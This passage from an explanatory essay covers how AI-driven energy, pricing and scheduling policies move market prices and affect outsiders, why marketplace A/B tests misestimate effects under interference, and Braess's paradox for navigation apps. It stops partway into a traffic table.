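In research on energy storage, an operator is called a price maker if its trades move the price and a price taker if they don't. *A Decision-Focused Predict-then-Bid Framework for Strategic Energy Storage* (2025) describes how to model both. For a price taker, the modeler replays historical prices to calculate what the battery would have earned. For a price maker, historical prices alone are not enough, because they come from a market without the battery. The price also depends on how much the battery charges or discharges, through a function that is zero when the battery is idle and increases from there. The 0.01x in the example is a simple function of this type.

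Modelers like the price-taker assumption partly because it saves work. *Impact of Bidding and Dispatch Models over Energy Storage Utilization* (2022) explains that if batteries can't move prices, they can't affect one another, so simulating one is enough. That simplification fails for the six owners. *Community Energy Storage Management for Welfare Optimization Using a Markov Decision Process* (2020) compared price-taking and price-making operators in simulation. The price maker earned more because the price taker misjudged its own income, and the price-taker assumption became less realistic as storage capacity grew.

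A battery too small to move the price can still earn less when larger users move it. Pan and colleagues ran a second simulation with 48 data-center sites on a simplified North American network, recalculating prices as the data centers moved their work. They then estimated what a 1 MW battery could earn. At a Texas location, its trading value over one summer week fell from $154 to $103 because data centers had moved work into some of the hours when power was nearly free, raising the price in those hours to about $10 per MWh. The loss was 13 percent at a location in Michigan and close to nothing at one in California.

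In a rough extrapolation, the Texas battery's payback period rose from 12 years to 17, exceeding its assumed life of 15 years. The data centers in this simulation paid nothing to move or interrupt jobs, so Pan and colleagues regard the data centers' response as an upper bound.

California's grid operator, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), publishes figures that come close to a real-world test. In CAISO's *2025 annual report on market issues and performance*, dated June 2026, its market monitors calculated what a new 100 MW battery could have earned in 2025 if it took prices as given. They compared this with what real batteries earned, in dollars per kilowatt of capacity per year:

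| Service | Price-taking model | Real batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Energy (buying low and selling high) | 39 | nearly 35 |
| Regulation (second-by-second balancing) | 39 | 9 |

The model's estimate is about right for energy but more than four times too high for regulation. The difference is mostly due to market size. The grid needs only a little regulation and many batteries compete to provide it, so a single battery is unlikely to sell as much as the model assumes. The simulated battery also plans a month at a time with prices that real operators can only forecast, so price impact does not explain the whole gap.

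### What happened to revenues as fleets grew

Battery capacity in CAISO's area grew from about 500 MW in 2020 to 13,000 MW at the end of 2024. According to CAISO's *2024 Special Report on Battery Storage* (2025), batteries' average net revenue fell from $103 per kilowatt in 2022 to $78 in 2023 and $53 in 2024. The report attributes the 2024 drop largely to lower peak prices and lower demand. Batteries probably contributed to the lower peak prices, since they sell during the peak. By 2025, according to Kurlinski's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), batteries often set the price in the evening peak, and they earned about $44 per kilowatt from energy and regulation combined.

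Monthly figures from Modo Energy, a market research firm, show both ends of the spread moving. *CAISO batteries earned $1.9/kW in February 2026* reports that revenue was down 56 percent from a year earlier. A fleet 42 percent larger had pushed up midday charging prices by 168 percent, though the percentage is so large partly because midday power is cheap to begin with. Evening prices had fallen by 37 percent, but Modo Energy attributes that to cheap natural gas, which is unrelated to batteries. Revenue then nearly doubled in March, to $3.70 per kilowatt, so a single bad month is weak evidence. Still, *Battery revenues in CAISO nearly double* (2026) shows the value of the daily spread in Southern California down by 43 percent from the previous March.

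Battery revenue fell most steeply in Texas. *ERCOT battery profits drop as market saturation reshapes Texas storage* (2025), by the energy data company Enverus, put average revenue at $149 per kilowatt in 2023 and projected $17 for 2025. Most of the 2023 revenue came from ancillary services, the reserves and regulation that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, buys to keep the grid stable. Revenue from these services fell by nearly 90 percent, according to ESS News' *Battery energy storage revenues for ancillary services fall nearly 90% in ERCOT* (2025). Meanwhile, the battery fleet nearly doubled in 2025 and reached 13.9 GW by early 2026, according to pv magazine USA's *ERCOT BESS interconnection applications drop 50% in H2 2025* (2026).

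Mild weather accounts for part of the fall in revenues. Modo Energy counted at least 61 percent fewer days of extreme heat in Texas in 2025 than in any other recent year, but it also found lower revenues at comparable temperatures.

Reserve figures from the state's independent market monitor also suggest that weather was not the only cause. Potomac Economics (2026) reports that spare capacity averaged about 5,000 MW from 2016 to 2022 and over 11,000 MW in 2025, mostly because of new solar and storage. In the earlier period it dropped below 3,000 MW for 30 to 160 hours a year, and it has not done so since 2023. Texas adds a surcharge to the energy price when reserves run short, and those hours are very profitable for batteries. McDonald (2025) reports in *Independent Market Monitor (IMM) Report* that by September 2025 the surcharge had little effect on prices. An elasticity estimated from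 ordinary hours would have missed this change, because most of the best hours disappeared rather than becoming slightly less profitable.

In Great Britain, a growing battery fleet hasn't always meant falling revenue. Gisbourne's *Another record-breaking year for UK battery storage as 4GWh comes online* reports that operating capacity in the United Kingdom grew by 45 percent in 2025. Yet Modo Energy's *ME BESS GB* put British revenue in October 2025 at an annual rate of £77,000 per MW, 36 percent above its July low, helped by new capacity contracts and higher prices for frequency response, a fast balancing service. Over the longer term, Baringa's *Why the smart money still backs batteries in Great Britain* (2025) reports that returns have declined since 2021 and 2022, when batteries had not yet saturated the frequency-response market.

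In all three places, early battery revenue came largely from small markets for balancing services, which a few gigawatts of batteries can fill. By Enverus's figures, a model that replays 2023 prices would have overstated Texas revenue in 2025 almost ninefold. Weather explains some of the gap, but a modeler could have predicted much of it by comparing the planned battery fleet with the size of the balancing market.

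### A test for modelers

Suppose an AI policy schedules charging for a fleet of electric vans that draws 50 MW, and the specification still holds if prices are off by up to 5 percent. The modeler wants to know whether the verifier can treat prices as fixed.

The first step is to calculate the policy's share of the market in the hour when that share is largest. If the grid supplies 25,000 MW in that hour, the share is 0.2 percent. The second step is to estimate the elasticities for that hour, using the low end of the plausible range. If they add up to 0.1, the price effect is 2 percent, which is within the limit.

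The modeler then has to count everyone else who will react to the same prices at the same time. Two such van fleets would move the price by 4 percent, and three would move it by 6 percent, which is too much. The count should include other companies' software and other kinds of equipment, as the data centers and batteries in Texas illustrate. It should also account for the fact that similar programs tend to pick the same hour.

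Finally, the modeler should check whether any power plant or line that serves the vans could reach its limit while they charge. If the depot is in an area that uses 1,000 MW and the line into the area reaches its limit, the vans account for 5 percent of the area's demand and raise the price there by 50 percent. The national figures are then irrelevant, and the world model must include the local network.

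If the policy passes, the certificate should record the size at which it would have failed. Here that is a total of 125 MW of vans and other flexible demand. Somebody can check this number again each year, or more often where fleets double as fast as they did in Texas. If the policy fails, the modeler can replace the fixed price with a price curve. In the battery example, adding one term, 0.01x, was enough to find the 500 MW limit.

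## How price changes carry effects to people outside the model

The test for the van fleet checks only whether the policy meets its own specification. A policy can pass it and still cost other people more than it saves its operator, because everyone who buys in the same hour pays the new price.

### Following a price change through the market

Suppose an AI policy schedules computing for a group of British data centers. It moves 500 MWh of demand from the evening, when power costs £90 per MWh, to an hour of the night when it costs £58. The extra demand raises the night price to £60. The operator saves £30 per MWh, or £15,000 in total. But other buyers take 10,000 MWh in that hour, so the £2 increase costs them £20,000.

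In a model that holds prices fixed, the operator's estimated saving would be £16,000 and the estimated effect on everyone else would be zero. These estimates are off by £1,000 for the operator, who can check the result against the bills, and by £20,000 for people whose bills the operator never sees.

Other electricity buyers then adjust. A chemical plant that makes chlorine at night because power is cheap may cut production or raise its prices. If electricity is 40 percent of its costs and the price rise lasts, its total costs rise by 1.4 percent. A water company that spends 1 percent of its budget on chlorine then faces an increase of 0.014 percent. The percentages shrink at each link, which is why a partial equilibrium analysis can often stop after one market. But if every firm passes its costs on in full, the total extra cost stays the same and is spread across so many water bills that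 nobody could trace it back to the data centers.

A smaller policy costs other buyers less, but not less relative to what the operator saves. If the operator moves 5 MWh instead of 500, the price rises by only 2 pence, which the operator can safely ignore. The other buyers still pay £200 more in total, while the operator saves £160.

The Texas battery in Pan and colleagues' simulation was one such outsider. If the larger battery fleet in California raised midday wholesale power prices, as Modo Energy reported, everyone else who bought wholesale power there at midday was also an outsider.

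### Transfers and real losses

The £20,000 goes to the owners of power plants, so economists call it a transfer. A real loss has no matching gain for anyone else, as when fuel is burned for no benefit.

Separating the two requires adding up the effects on every group. Suppose that many identical gas plants supply the evening power at a cost of £90, so the evening price doesn't change when demand falls. Suppose also that the other night buyers keep buying the same amount, and that the cost of generating the extra night power rises steadily from £58 to £60 per MWh.

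| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Data-center operator | +£15,000 |
| Other night buyers | −£20,000 |
| Owners of night-time power plants | +£20,500 |
| Total | +£15,500 |

The total is the real gain: £29,500 worth of night generation has replaced £45,000 worth of evening generation.

A safety specification that limits "total cost" is therefore ambiguous. The cost of producing power falls by £15,500, but the combined bills of all buyers rise by £5,000, so the policy passes or fails depending on which total the limit covers. Neither total shows which buyers pay more. If the pattern repeats every night, the other buyers lose £7.3 million a year, yet the policy will still count as an improvement under a specification that covers only production costs. Protecting particular people requires a separate limit, such as a cap on what the policy may add to household bills. The verifier can check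 that limit only if the world model includes both the price and the households' purchases.

Some engineers and economists would reply that a safety specification should ignore transfers and leave fairness to the tax system, which is reasonable if the transfers cancel. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) worked out when they do. They imagine a small tax that changes prices, have the government compensate every household for the effects, and check whether any money is left over. If there is, the tax could have made everyone better off.

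For a small price change, the transfers cancel and, by the envelope argument, changes in what people buy and sell hardly matter. Starting from an economy without taxes, what remains per unit of tax is

money left over = Π − B.

Π and B measure the effects of changes in conditions that affect people directly but that no single trader controls, such as pollution. Π is the resulting rise in firms' profits, and B is the extra money households need to stay as well off. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that poor information and missing markets create many more such conditions. For example, if employers can't judge applicants' skill, the average skill of the applicants is one. A price change that draws the best workers elsewhere leaves every employer with worse hires at the same wage. Π and B are both zero when there is full information, a complete set of markets and no pollution, but otherwise they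 cancel only by coincidence.

A missing insurance market has the same effect. Suppose a policy adds £50 to a household's heating bill in a cold month and takes £50 off in a mild one. The household used to have £100 left in the cold month and £200 in the mild month, and now it has £50 and £250. Its average is still £150, and the power company's average income is also unchanged. But money is worth more to the household when it has less of it. On the common assumption that an extra pound is worth half as much to someone with twice the money, the change is as bad for the household as losing about £30 every month. A company with many shareholders is barely affected by the swings, so it gains too little to offset the household's loss. If the household could buy fair insurance against cold months, only the average would matter and the loss would disappear.

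The cancellation also assumes that all profits go to people inside the economy. If 40 percent of the night power comes through a cable from abroad, £8,000 of the £20,000 leaves Britain. Under a specification about the welfare of British residents, that £8,000 is a real loss.

The price effects that don't cancel out may be small, and they can be beneficial. A battery fleet that lowers prices in cold weeks helps an uninsured household by more than the money the household saves. But a modeler who sets all price effects on outsiders to zero is assuming complete markets and good information, an assumption Greenwald and Stiglitz consider false for practically every economy.

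### When other people's reactions cancel the benefit

The best-known estimates of the size of these effects come from public policies. In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber simulated a nationwide $500 increase in US college tuition subsidies. Their model covered several generations of people with different abilities, who choose whether to attend college and how much to save. They fitted it to the American economy of the mid-1980s and assumed that a tax would fund the subsidy.

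With wages fixed, college attendance rose by 5.3 percent. Once wages could adjust, it rose by 0.46 percent, less than a tenth as much. More graduates meant lower pay for graduates, and students who foresaw this had little reason to enroll. Even a small drop in pay can deter them because it lasts for a whole career. If a student receives the extra $500 in each of four years, a pay cut of $50 a year over 40 years would cancel out that $2,000, ignoring interest.

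The researchers also simulated a $5,000 subsidy, large enough to show who gains and who loses. The amounts below are changes in lifetime value, in 1995 dollars. The last column includes the new taxes, the subsidy and the non-financial burdens of college.

| Group | Share of people | Change in earnings at the old tax rate | Overall gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never attend college | 52.8% | +9,512 | −24 |
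| Attend only with the subsidy | 2.5% | −4,231 | +1,411 |
| Attend only without the subsidy | 0.3% | −46,711 | −879 |
| Attend either way | 44.4% | −7,654 | +420 |

Almost everyone in the table would make the same decision about college with or without the subsidy, yet the resulting wage changes affect them by thousands of dollars. Workers without a degree become scarcer, so their wages rise, but the tax takes the entire gain. A study that used them as an unaffected comparison group would get the wrong answer.

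These numbers come from simulations, so they depend on the model, although Heckman and colleagues found the same pattern under several other assumptions. If students assume that current wages will last, the short-run rise in enrollment is much closer to the fixed-wage prediction of 5.3 percent. A pilot that ran for only a year or two could then seem to confirm that prediction before wages had adjusted.

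An experiment in France measured a similar cancellation directly. In *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, Crepon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) tested intensive job-search counseling for young, educated job-seekers in 235 local labor markets. They randomly assigned each area a share of eligible people to be offered counseling (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent), then randomly chose which people would get the offers. This let them compare people without an offer in areas that had the program with similar people in areas that didn't.

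J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement*, a summary from the research network whose members ran the study, reports that nearly 30,000 people took part. After eight months, people offered the program were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than people in the same area who were not. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job-seekers in areas without the program, and in the most competitive job markets this shortfall was 7.7 points. Overall, people with an offer were only about 0.4 points ahead of job-seekers in areas without the program, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. After twelve months, the advantage of having an offer had also disappeared.

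Low take-up explains part of the disappointing result. Only 35 percent of those with an offer enrolled, and the rest faced tougher competition without any help. Still, in an ordinary trial, which compares people within the same area, the 2.5 points would have looked like a success.

The untreated job-seekers might have done worse only because counselors had less time for them, but a Swedish experiment, also randomized at two levels, makes this less likely as a general explanation. *Does job search assistance reduce unemployment?* (Cheung, Egebark and colleagues, 2019) found that help with job search lowered unemployment among those who received it and raised it among those who didn't. The help worked mainly because caseworkers passed on vacancies, and the harm to others arose in the labor market, not from stretched resources.

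A policy can affect people outside the model even if no wage changes. If one applicant fills a vacancy, another has to keep looking. Greenwald and Stiglitz treat search times and queues as conditions that no single trader controls. A world model with a perfect price curve would still miss this effect if it left out the number of vacancies.

### When other people gain too

Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, found the opposite in rural Kenya. The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households. The experiment covered 653 villages, divided into groups in which either two-thirds or one-third of the villages received transfers. At their peak, the transfers equaled over 15 percent of annual output in the villages that received them.

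Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they otherwise would have. Recipients' spending was up by about the same percentage at that point, although they had probably spent more earlier. Nonrecipients gained from recipients' spending at local businesses, not from gifts or borrowing. Revenue at those businesses rose by 65 percent in villages with transfers and by 48 percent in villages without them, and much of the increase became wages.

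Prices rose by an average of only 0.1 percent despite so much new spending, according to monthly data the researchers collected on 70 products in all 61 local markets. A model that held prices fixed would have been almost exactly right about shop prices but would still have missed the 13 percent effect on outsiders. Small price changes therefore don't prove that outsiders are unaffected. Hourly pay for workers in households without transfers did seem to rise, by 19 cents from a base of 70 cents, but that estimate is only marginally significant.

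Egger and colleagues also estimated that each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50. Recipients spent roughly 76 cents of each dollar on things produced locally. If whoever earned those 76 cents also spent 76 percent of them locally, and so on, the total would be

0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 0.76 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 3.2.

The measured figure is lower and has a standard error of 1.4, so the true value could still be 1. The evidence that non-recipients spent more is stronger.

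Egger and colleagues suggest that local businesses had idle capacity, though they call this explanation speculative. The typical shop or workshop has no workers except its owner, and the average non-farm business sees 1.9 customers an hour. A miller who spends much of the day waiting for customers can grind more grain without raising the price. Other places may have less idle capacity. Egger and colleagues cite estimates by Filmer and others that transfers in the Philippines raised the prices of protein-rich foods by 5 to 7 percent, and they leave explaining the difference to future research.

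The money in Kenya also came from outside donors. If the villages had paid for it through local taxes, as Americans pay for the simulated tuition subsidy through theirs, taxed villagers would have spent less, offsetting some of the gain.

### What decides who gains and how much

Whether outsiders gain or lose depends largely on which side of the market they are on. French job-seekers without counseling competed with those who had it. Graduates who would have gone to college anyway compete with the new graduates. In Kenya, many non-recipients sold their goods and labor to the recipients. The data centers harm other night buyers, who compete with them for power, and benefit the power plants that sell it.

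How much competitors lose depends on whether supply can grow. The elasticities in the price-impact formula also give the share of a policy's extra demand that new supply meets:

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + |demand elasticity|).

With a supply elasticity of 0.2 and a demand elasticity of −0.05, new supply meets 80 percent of the added demand and other buyers give up the remaining 20 percent. If supply can't grow at all, as with a fixed number of vacancies, whatever one person gains, someone else gives up. The tuition model is in between, because employers will hire more graduates but only at lower pay. The Kenyan businesses seem to have been able to expand supply so easily that almost nobody had to give anything up.

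Suppose an AI policy orders a drug earlier for one group of hospitals and cuts that group's shortages from 10 boxes a month to 4. If the factory is already at full capacity, other hospitals will be short 6 more boxes a month. A trial within the first group would look successful even though the country has the same number of boxes as before. If the factory can add a shift at the same cost per box, no other hospital loses. If the steadier orders persuade the factory's owners to build a second production line, the other hospitals may have fewer shortages too. To tell these cases apart, the modeler must find out how much spare capacity the factory has and how quickly it could add more, which is usually easier than predicting what every hospital will order.

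## Why A/B tests of marketplace policies misestimate their effect

A trial in one group of hospitals does not show what would happen if every hospital used the policy. Companies that run online marketplaces routinely face this problem because they use A/B tests to decide which changes to launch.

In an A/B test, a company randomly gives a change to some users or products (the treatment group), withholds it from others (the control group), and compares the two groups' average outcomes. The company wants to know the effect of full rollout, which is the outcome if everyone had the change minus the outcome if no one did. The comparison measures this effect only if treating one user or product doesn't change the outcomes of others. This condition is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), and a violation of it is called interference.

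A/B tests record how real people react to a new policy while the market is still partly under the old one, so they are a worse source of data for a world model than they seem.

### A gain that disappears at full rollout

Suppose a holiday-rental site has 100 listings, and guests make 1,000 bookings a month whatever the site does. The site gives 50 randomly chosen listings an AI tool that writes better descriptions. The treated listings get 12 bookings each and the controls get 8, so the test shows a 50 percent gain. When all 100 listings have the tool, none has an advantage, and each gets 10 bookings, the same as before the test.

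A larger test with a million listings would give the site the same wrong answer with a smaller margin of error. Treating fewer listings doesn't correct the error either. If guests are still 1.5 times as likely to choose a treated listing and only 10 have the tool, those 10 get 14.3 bookings each and the others get 9.5, so the measured gain is again 50 percent.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, describe interference with a simple equation. Leaving out random noise, a listing's bookings are

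α + βZ + γρ,

where Z is 1 if the listing is treated and 0 if not, and ρ is the share of its competitors that are treated. In the example, α is 10, β is 4 and γ is −4. With half the listings treated, the equation gives 10 + 4 − 2 = 12 for a treated listing and 10 − 2 = 8 for a control. The test measures β, or 4 extra bookings, but full rollout delivers β + γ, which is zero.

In social networks, β and γ often have the same sign. If a campaign persuades some people to get vaccinated, their friends may follow, so a test understates the benefit. In a marketplace, sellers compete for the same customers, so β and γ usually have opposite signs and a test overstates the effect.

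### How scarcity determines the bias

The rental site could have randomized guests instead of listings, showing half the guests the new descriptions on every listing and the other half the old ones. Since guests make 1,000 bookings whichever descriptions they see, each half would make 500, and the test would correctly show no effect.

Randomizing guests fails when rooms are scarce. Suppose 3,000 guests want the 1,000 available bookings, and a new search page helps people book faster. The half with the new page might get 600 bookings and the other half 400. The test again shows a 50 percent gain, although the site will still have only 1,000 bookings to sell after full rollout. In this market, a listing-side test of a better description would correctly show no gain, because every listing fills up with or without it.

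Johari, Li and colleagues (2020) proved in *Experimental Design in Two-Sided Platforms* that this pattern holds in a general model where customers arrive over time, choose an available listing or leave, and occupy what they book for a while. As customers become very scarce relative to listings, the bias of customer-side tests disappears, but the bias of listing-side tests remains. As listings become very scarce, the reverse happens. In between, both designs are biased. A seaside town might have empty rooms in November and none in August, so a design that works well in one season can give misleading estimates in the other.

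Johari, Page and Weintraub (2023), in *Price Experimentation and Interference*, applied a version of this model to small price changes. When customers are scarce, their formulas imply that a listing-side test overstates the effect on bookings by a factor of

1 / (1 − share of visitors who book).

If a fifth of visitors book something, the test overstates the effect by 25 percent. If half do, the test's estimate is twice the true effect. Only visitors who would otherwise have left without booking can add to total bookings, and there are fewer of them when more visitors already book.

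### Field evidence from eBay and Airbnb

Blake and Coey made an early measurement of this error in 2014 by re-analyzing an experiment on the auction site eBay. An auction has one winner, so a treated bidder who wins may take the item from someone in the control group. Johari and colleagues report that this interference among bidders made the estimated effect wrong by a factor of two.

Holtz and colleagues measured interference on Airbnb, the home-rental site, by running two kinds of experiment at the same time. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb charged guests higher fees on some of the 2.6 million listings in the study and lower fees on others. The researchers grouped listings that people tended to view in the same search session into clusters of at most 1,000. In a randomly chosen quarter of the clusters, they randomized each listing separately, as in an ordinary A/B test. In each of the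 remaining clusters, every listing got the same fee.

The fee change and the dates were the same in both tests, so any difference in the results beyond chance had to come from the design. The higher fee reduced bookings per listing by 0.345 in the ordinary test and by 0.277 in the clustered test. The difference is statistically significant and equals 19.76 percent of the ordinary test's estimate. It is a lower bound on the interference, since guests sometimes compare listings from different clusters.

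An earlier draft, *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2020), put the share at 32.60 percent. Some papers still cite about one third, but the published 2025 estimate replaces that figure.

Holtz and colleagues think the interference came mainly from guests who saw both fee levels and chose the cheaper listings. They think hosts copying one another's prices was a less likely cause, because only 21.3 percent of hosts had opened even one competing listing in their own area in the month before the experiment. Interference seemed worse where guests were scarce, as the theory predicts for a listing-side test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

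The 2020 draft also describes an experiment on the algorithm that suggests prices to Airbnb's hosts. The new version suggested higher prices on average, and an ordinary test showed a statistically significant loss of bookings. In the clustered test, the loss was smaller and not significant. Interference accounted for an estimated 54.16 percent of the apparent effect, but the difference between the two tests could have been due to chance. Many hosts ignore the suggestions, which dilutes the effect and makes interference hard to detect even with a large sample. A company testing an AI system that only gives advice should expect the same difficulty.

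### When a pricing test gets the sign wrong

Overstating an effect does limited harm if the company would have made the same decision anyway. But a pricing test can suggest that a price rise will reduce profit when it would actually increase profit.

When a seller raises a price, it earns more on each sale but makes fewer sales. In a listing-side test, which raises prices on only some listings, some customers who avoid the more expensive listings book a control listing instead. The test counts each of these bookings as a lost sale for the treated group and an extra sale for the control group. After full rollout, there are no cheaper control listings to switch to, so the real loss of sales is smaller than the test's estimate.

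Johari and colleagues illustrated the problem with published estimates for cheap Airbnb listings in Boston, where providing a night costs $81.40 and the price elasticity of demand is −2.33. Suppose the price is $120 and the test raises it by 1 percent on half the listings. Suppose also that this raises the control listings' sales by 1 percent, meaning the *cross-price elasticity* is 1. The rest is arithmetic:

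| | Change in sales | Change in profit |
|---|---|---|
| Treated listings in the test | −3.33% | −0.3% |
| Control listings in the test | +1.00% | +1.0% |
| All listings after full rollout | −2.33% | +0.7% |

The treated listings earn about 1.3 percent less than the controls, so the company would keep or cut its price, even though raising the price everywhere would increase profit by 0.7 percent.

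With half the listings treated, the sign is wrong when

0 ≤ price / (price − cost) − |own-price elasticity| ≤ 2 × cross-price elasticity,

provided at least one of the inequalities is strict. The first inequality means that the price is no higher than the level that maximizes profit. The second means that the gain from raising it is small enough for customers' switching to hide. In the Boston example, the middle term is 0.78 and the right-hand side is 2. If the elasticities are the same at every price, the test gives the wrong sign anywhere between about $106 and $143.

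The published estimates include neither the actual price nor the cross-price elasticity, so the example shows only that the error is plausible. Johari and colleagues found similar ranges for every type of listing they checked in ten American cities. The error goes in only one direction, because the test's expected result has the right sign whenever a price rise would reduce profit.

A company that kept adjusting its price after such tests would end up charging too little. In the researchers' simulations, it lost more than 4 percent of the maximum profit in a balanced market and 20 to 40 percent in very unbalanced ones. An AI pricing policy tuned this way would be far from optimal, though its owner would think it had reached the optimum.

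### Ways to reduce interference

The simplest remedy is to correct the result of an ordinary test. Johari and colleagues show that if exactly half the listings are treated, the company can add twice the change in the control group's sales since before the test to the measured difference between the groups. In the Boston example, the difference is −4.33 percentage points and the control group's sales rose by 1 point, so the corrected estimate is −4.33 + 2 = −2.33 points, which equals the true effect.

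The correction depends on demand staying steady. If a festival had raised all sales by another percentage point, the control group's gain would be 2 points and the corrected effect would be −0.33. The method is also less precise because it measures the correction from the control group alone.

Clustering doesn't require such an assumption about demand. Holtz and colleagues proved, for their linear model, that clustering never increases the bias if treating a listing affects all its competitors in the same direction. How much it helps depends on how well the clusters match the choices customers consider, and randomly formed clusters hardly help. The main drawback is that estimates are less precise, because listings in the same cluster don't provide independent evidence. The clustered part of the Airbnb experiment had almost two million listings but only 5,960 clusters to randomize.

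A *switchback* test switches the whole market between two policies, for example using the new one in some randomly chosen hours and the old one in the rest, so no customer sees both at once. This works well in markets where customers decide quickly, such as ride-hailing. On Airbnb, guests often return several times over days or weeks before booking, so someone who sees a high fee on Monday may book under a low one on Tuesday. Frequent changes can also confuse people.

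*Two-sided randomization* assigns both customers and listings to groups, and applies the change only when a treated customer looks at a treated listing. This lets the company compare treated customers' choices with those of control customers looking at the same listings. According to Columbia Business School, the company can use this design to measure competition among sellers and among buyers and adjust for both. Johari and colleagues found that suitable versions are unbiased when either side of the market is very scarce, and that more elaborate versions reduce the bias when neither side is, but make the estimates somewhat noisier.

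Some changes don't fit this design. A tool that helps hosts set prices applies to a host, not to one pairing of host and guest. If the change is to a price, two customers will see different prices for the same room.

### Instacart and the limits of price tests

Many customers object to such differences. *Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (Habibi, Khanalizadeh and Ziaeian, 2026) describes the case of Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company. Consumer Reports found that shoppers were paying different prices for identical items at the same store, and said this could affect a household's spending by up to $1,200 a year. In its survey, 72 percent of Instacart users opposed the practice, whatever the reason for it. Instacart announced in December 2025 that it would end its item price tests. Amazon had apologized and paid refunds after a similar experiment with DVD prices in 2000.

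Habibi and colleagues propose a design in which everyone sees the same price for a given item. It relies on people paying most attention to the top of a list. The company randomly divides items into a treated group, an equally large untreated group, and a buffer group that also keeps its old prices. Half of all searches show the treated items first and the untreated ones last, and the other half do the reverse. Comparing bookings near the top of the two lists gives an estimate of the effect of full rollout.

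They tested the idea in simulations based on hotel searches on the travel site Expedia. The simulated price rise reduced bookings by 6.91 percent at full rollout. Over 500 runs, the designs gave these results:

| Design | Average estimate | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary listing-side test | −10.28% | 2.79 |
| Clustered test | −6.05% | 13.45 |
| Prioritized ranking, assumed curve | −8.25% | 1.62 |
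| Prioritized ranking, flexible curve | −6.22% | 2.75 |

The two versions of prioritized ranking differ in how they extrapolate from a few treated items at the top of a list to a market where every item is treated. The clustered test's estimate is nearly right on average, but its standard deviation is almost twice the true effect, so a single test would often give an estimate with the wrong sign.

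Prioritized ranking makes some customers scroll past less suitable hotels. It also assumes there are enough rooms for everyone, so it can't be used in the seaside town in August. No results from a live marketplace are available yet to confirm the simulations.

### The cost of separating the market into two

A more thorough option is to split customers and sellers into separate treatment and control markets, so that customers deal only with sellers in their own group. This removes competition between the groups, and video platforms often use it to test how they promote new creators. But it leaves each customer with fewer sellers to choose from.

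In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), Shen, Li and colleagues at Snap measured the losses from separating a market on a large video platform. They ran the same policy in every group and changed only the number of creators whose new videos each group could see. When the share of creators fell from 70 to 10 percent, with the number of viewers unchanged, people spent 12.3 percent less time on new videos and finished 19.0 percent fewer of them. In a smaller market, with 2 percent of creators and 2 percent of viewers, the losses were 29.8 and 41.8 percent. Because the policy was the same in every group, these losses came from separating the market.

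These effects apply only to new videos from creators whom the viewer doesn't already follow. Effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, and viewing of established content rose slightly. In a real test, both groups would also be missing the same share of creators, so most of the loss would cancel out of the comparison. The remaining concern is that the company tests its policy in a market with fewer creators than the one where the policy will be used.

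Growth may not solve this problem. In the researchers' model, a viewer watches the best match among the available videos. If exceptionally good matches are rare but very valuable, keeping a fraction p of the creators reduces the quality of the best match by

1 − p^(1/α),

where a smaller α means that exceptional matches matter more. The size of the catalog doesn't appear in the formula. With the value of α fitted to viewing time, limiting the loss to 5 percent would require 47 percent of all creators and viewers in each group, so the platform could run only one such test at a time. For finished videos, each group would need more than half, which is impossible. Shen and colleagues could not establish that match quality really follows this pattern, and they use it as a cautious benchmark. At the 2 percent level, the real losses were even larger than it predicted.

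### What happens after the test

Even a test free of interference measures only the reactions that occur while it runs. The Airbnb fee experiment lasted six days. Guests could choose a cheaper room in that time, but few people would buy an apartment, renovate one or leave the business over a six-day change in fees. Johari and colleagues explicitly leave sellers' price responses out of their analysis of platform fees because experiments tend to be short.

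Suppose 100 hosts each earn $1,000 a month, and a test correctly shows that a new policy will raise this to $1,100. In the two years after the site launches the policy, the higher income attracts 10 more hosts. If guests' total spending stays at $110,000 a month, each of the 110 hosts earns $1,000 again. A certificate guaranteeing hosts at least $1,050 a month would have been correct in the first month but no longer true after two years.

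Investment may instead increase total spending, because hosts who expect the higher income to last may improve their rooms and attract guests who would otherwise have stayed in hotels. Guests may also need several trips to notice that a ranking favors expensive rooms, and hosts may need months to work out what moves them up the list.

Running the test longer captures some of this, particularly if it covers whole cities. But as with Lucas's temporary tax credit, people respond differently to a change they expect to end. A host who knows the higher income comes from a one-year trial has little reason to buy a second apartment. To predict entry, the modeler needs evidence from changes that people expected to last, such as how many hosts joined after past increases in income.

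## When many people follow the same optimized advice

An A/B test on a small share of users can also miss problems that appear only when most people use the product. For example, a navigation app recommends the fastest route in current traffic. This is good advice for one driver, but if thousands follow it, the route fills up and is no longer the fastest. This can happen even if nobody behaves strategically, because many people choosing the option that looks best under current conditions can change those conditions.

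### A free road that makes every trip longer

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down. Suppose 4,000 cars travel from Start to End each morning, and T is the number of cars on a given stretch. There are two routes:

- Start to A takes T/100 minutes, and A to End takes 45 minutes.
- Start to B takes 45 minutes, and B to End takes T/100 minutes.

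Drivers split evenly between the routes, so every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A to B to End needs only about 40 minutes, and others follow. Once all 4,000 cars go this way, the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching alone, because an old route would now take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. If the city closed the link, everyone would save 15 minutes.

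Now suppose only people with a navigation app know about the link. The app sends all of them over it, and this is the fastest route for each of them. The other drivers split evenly between the old routes.

| Share of drivers with the app | App users' trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65 | 65 |
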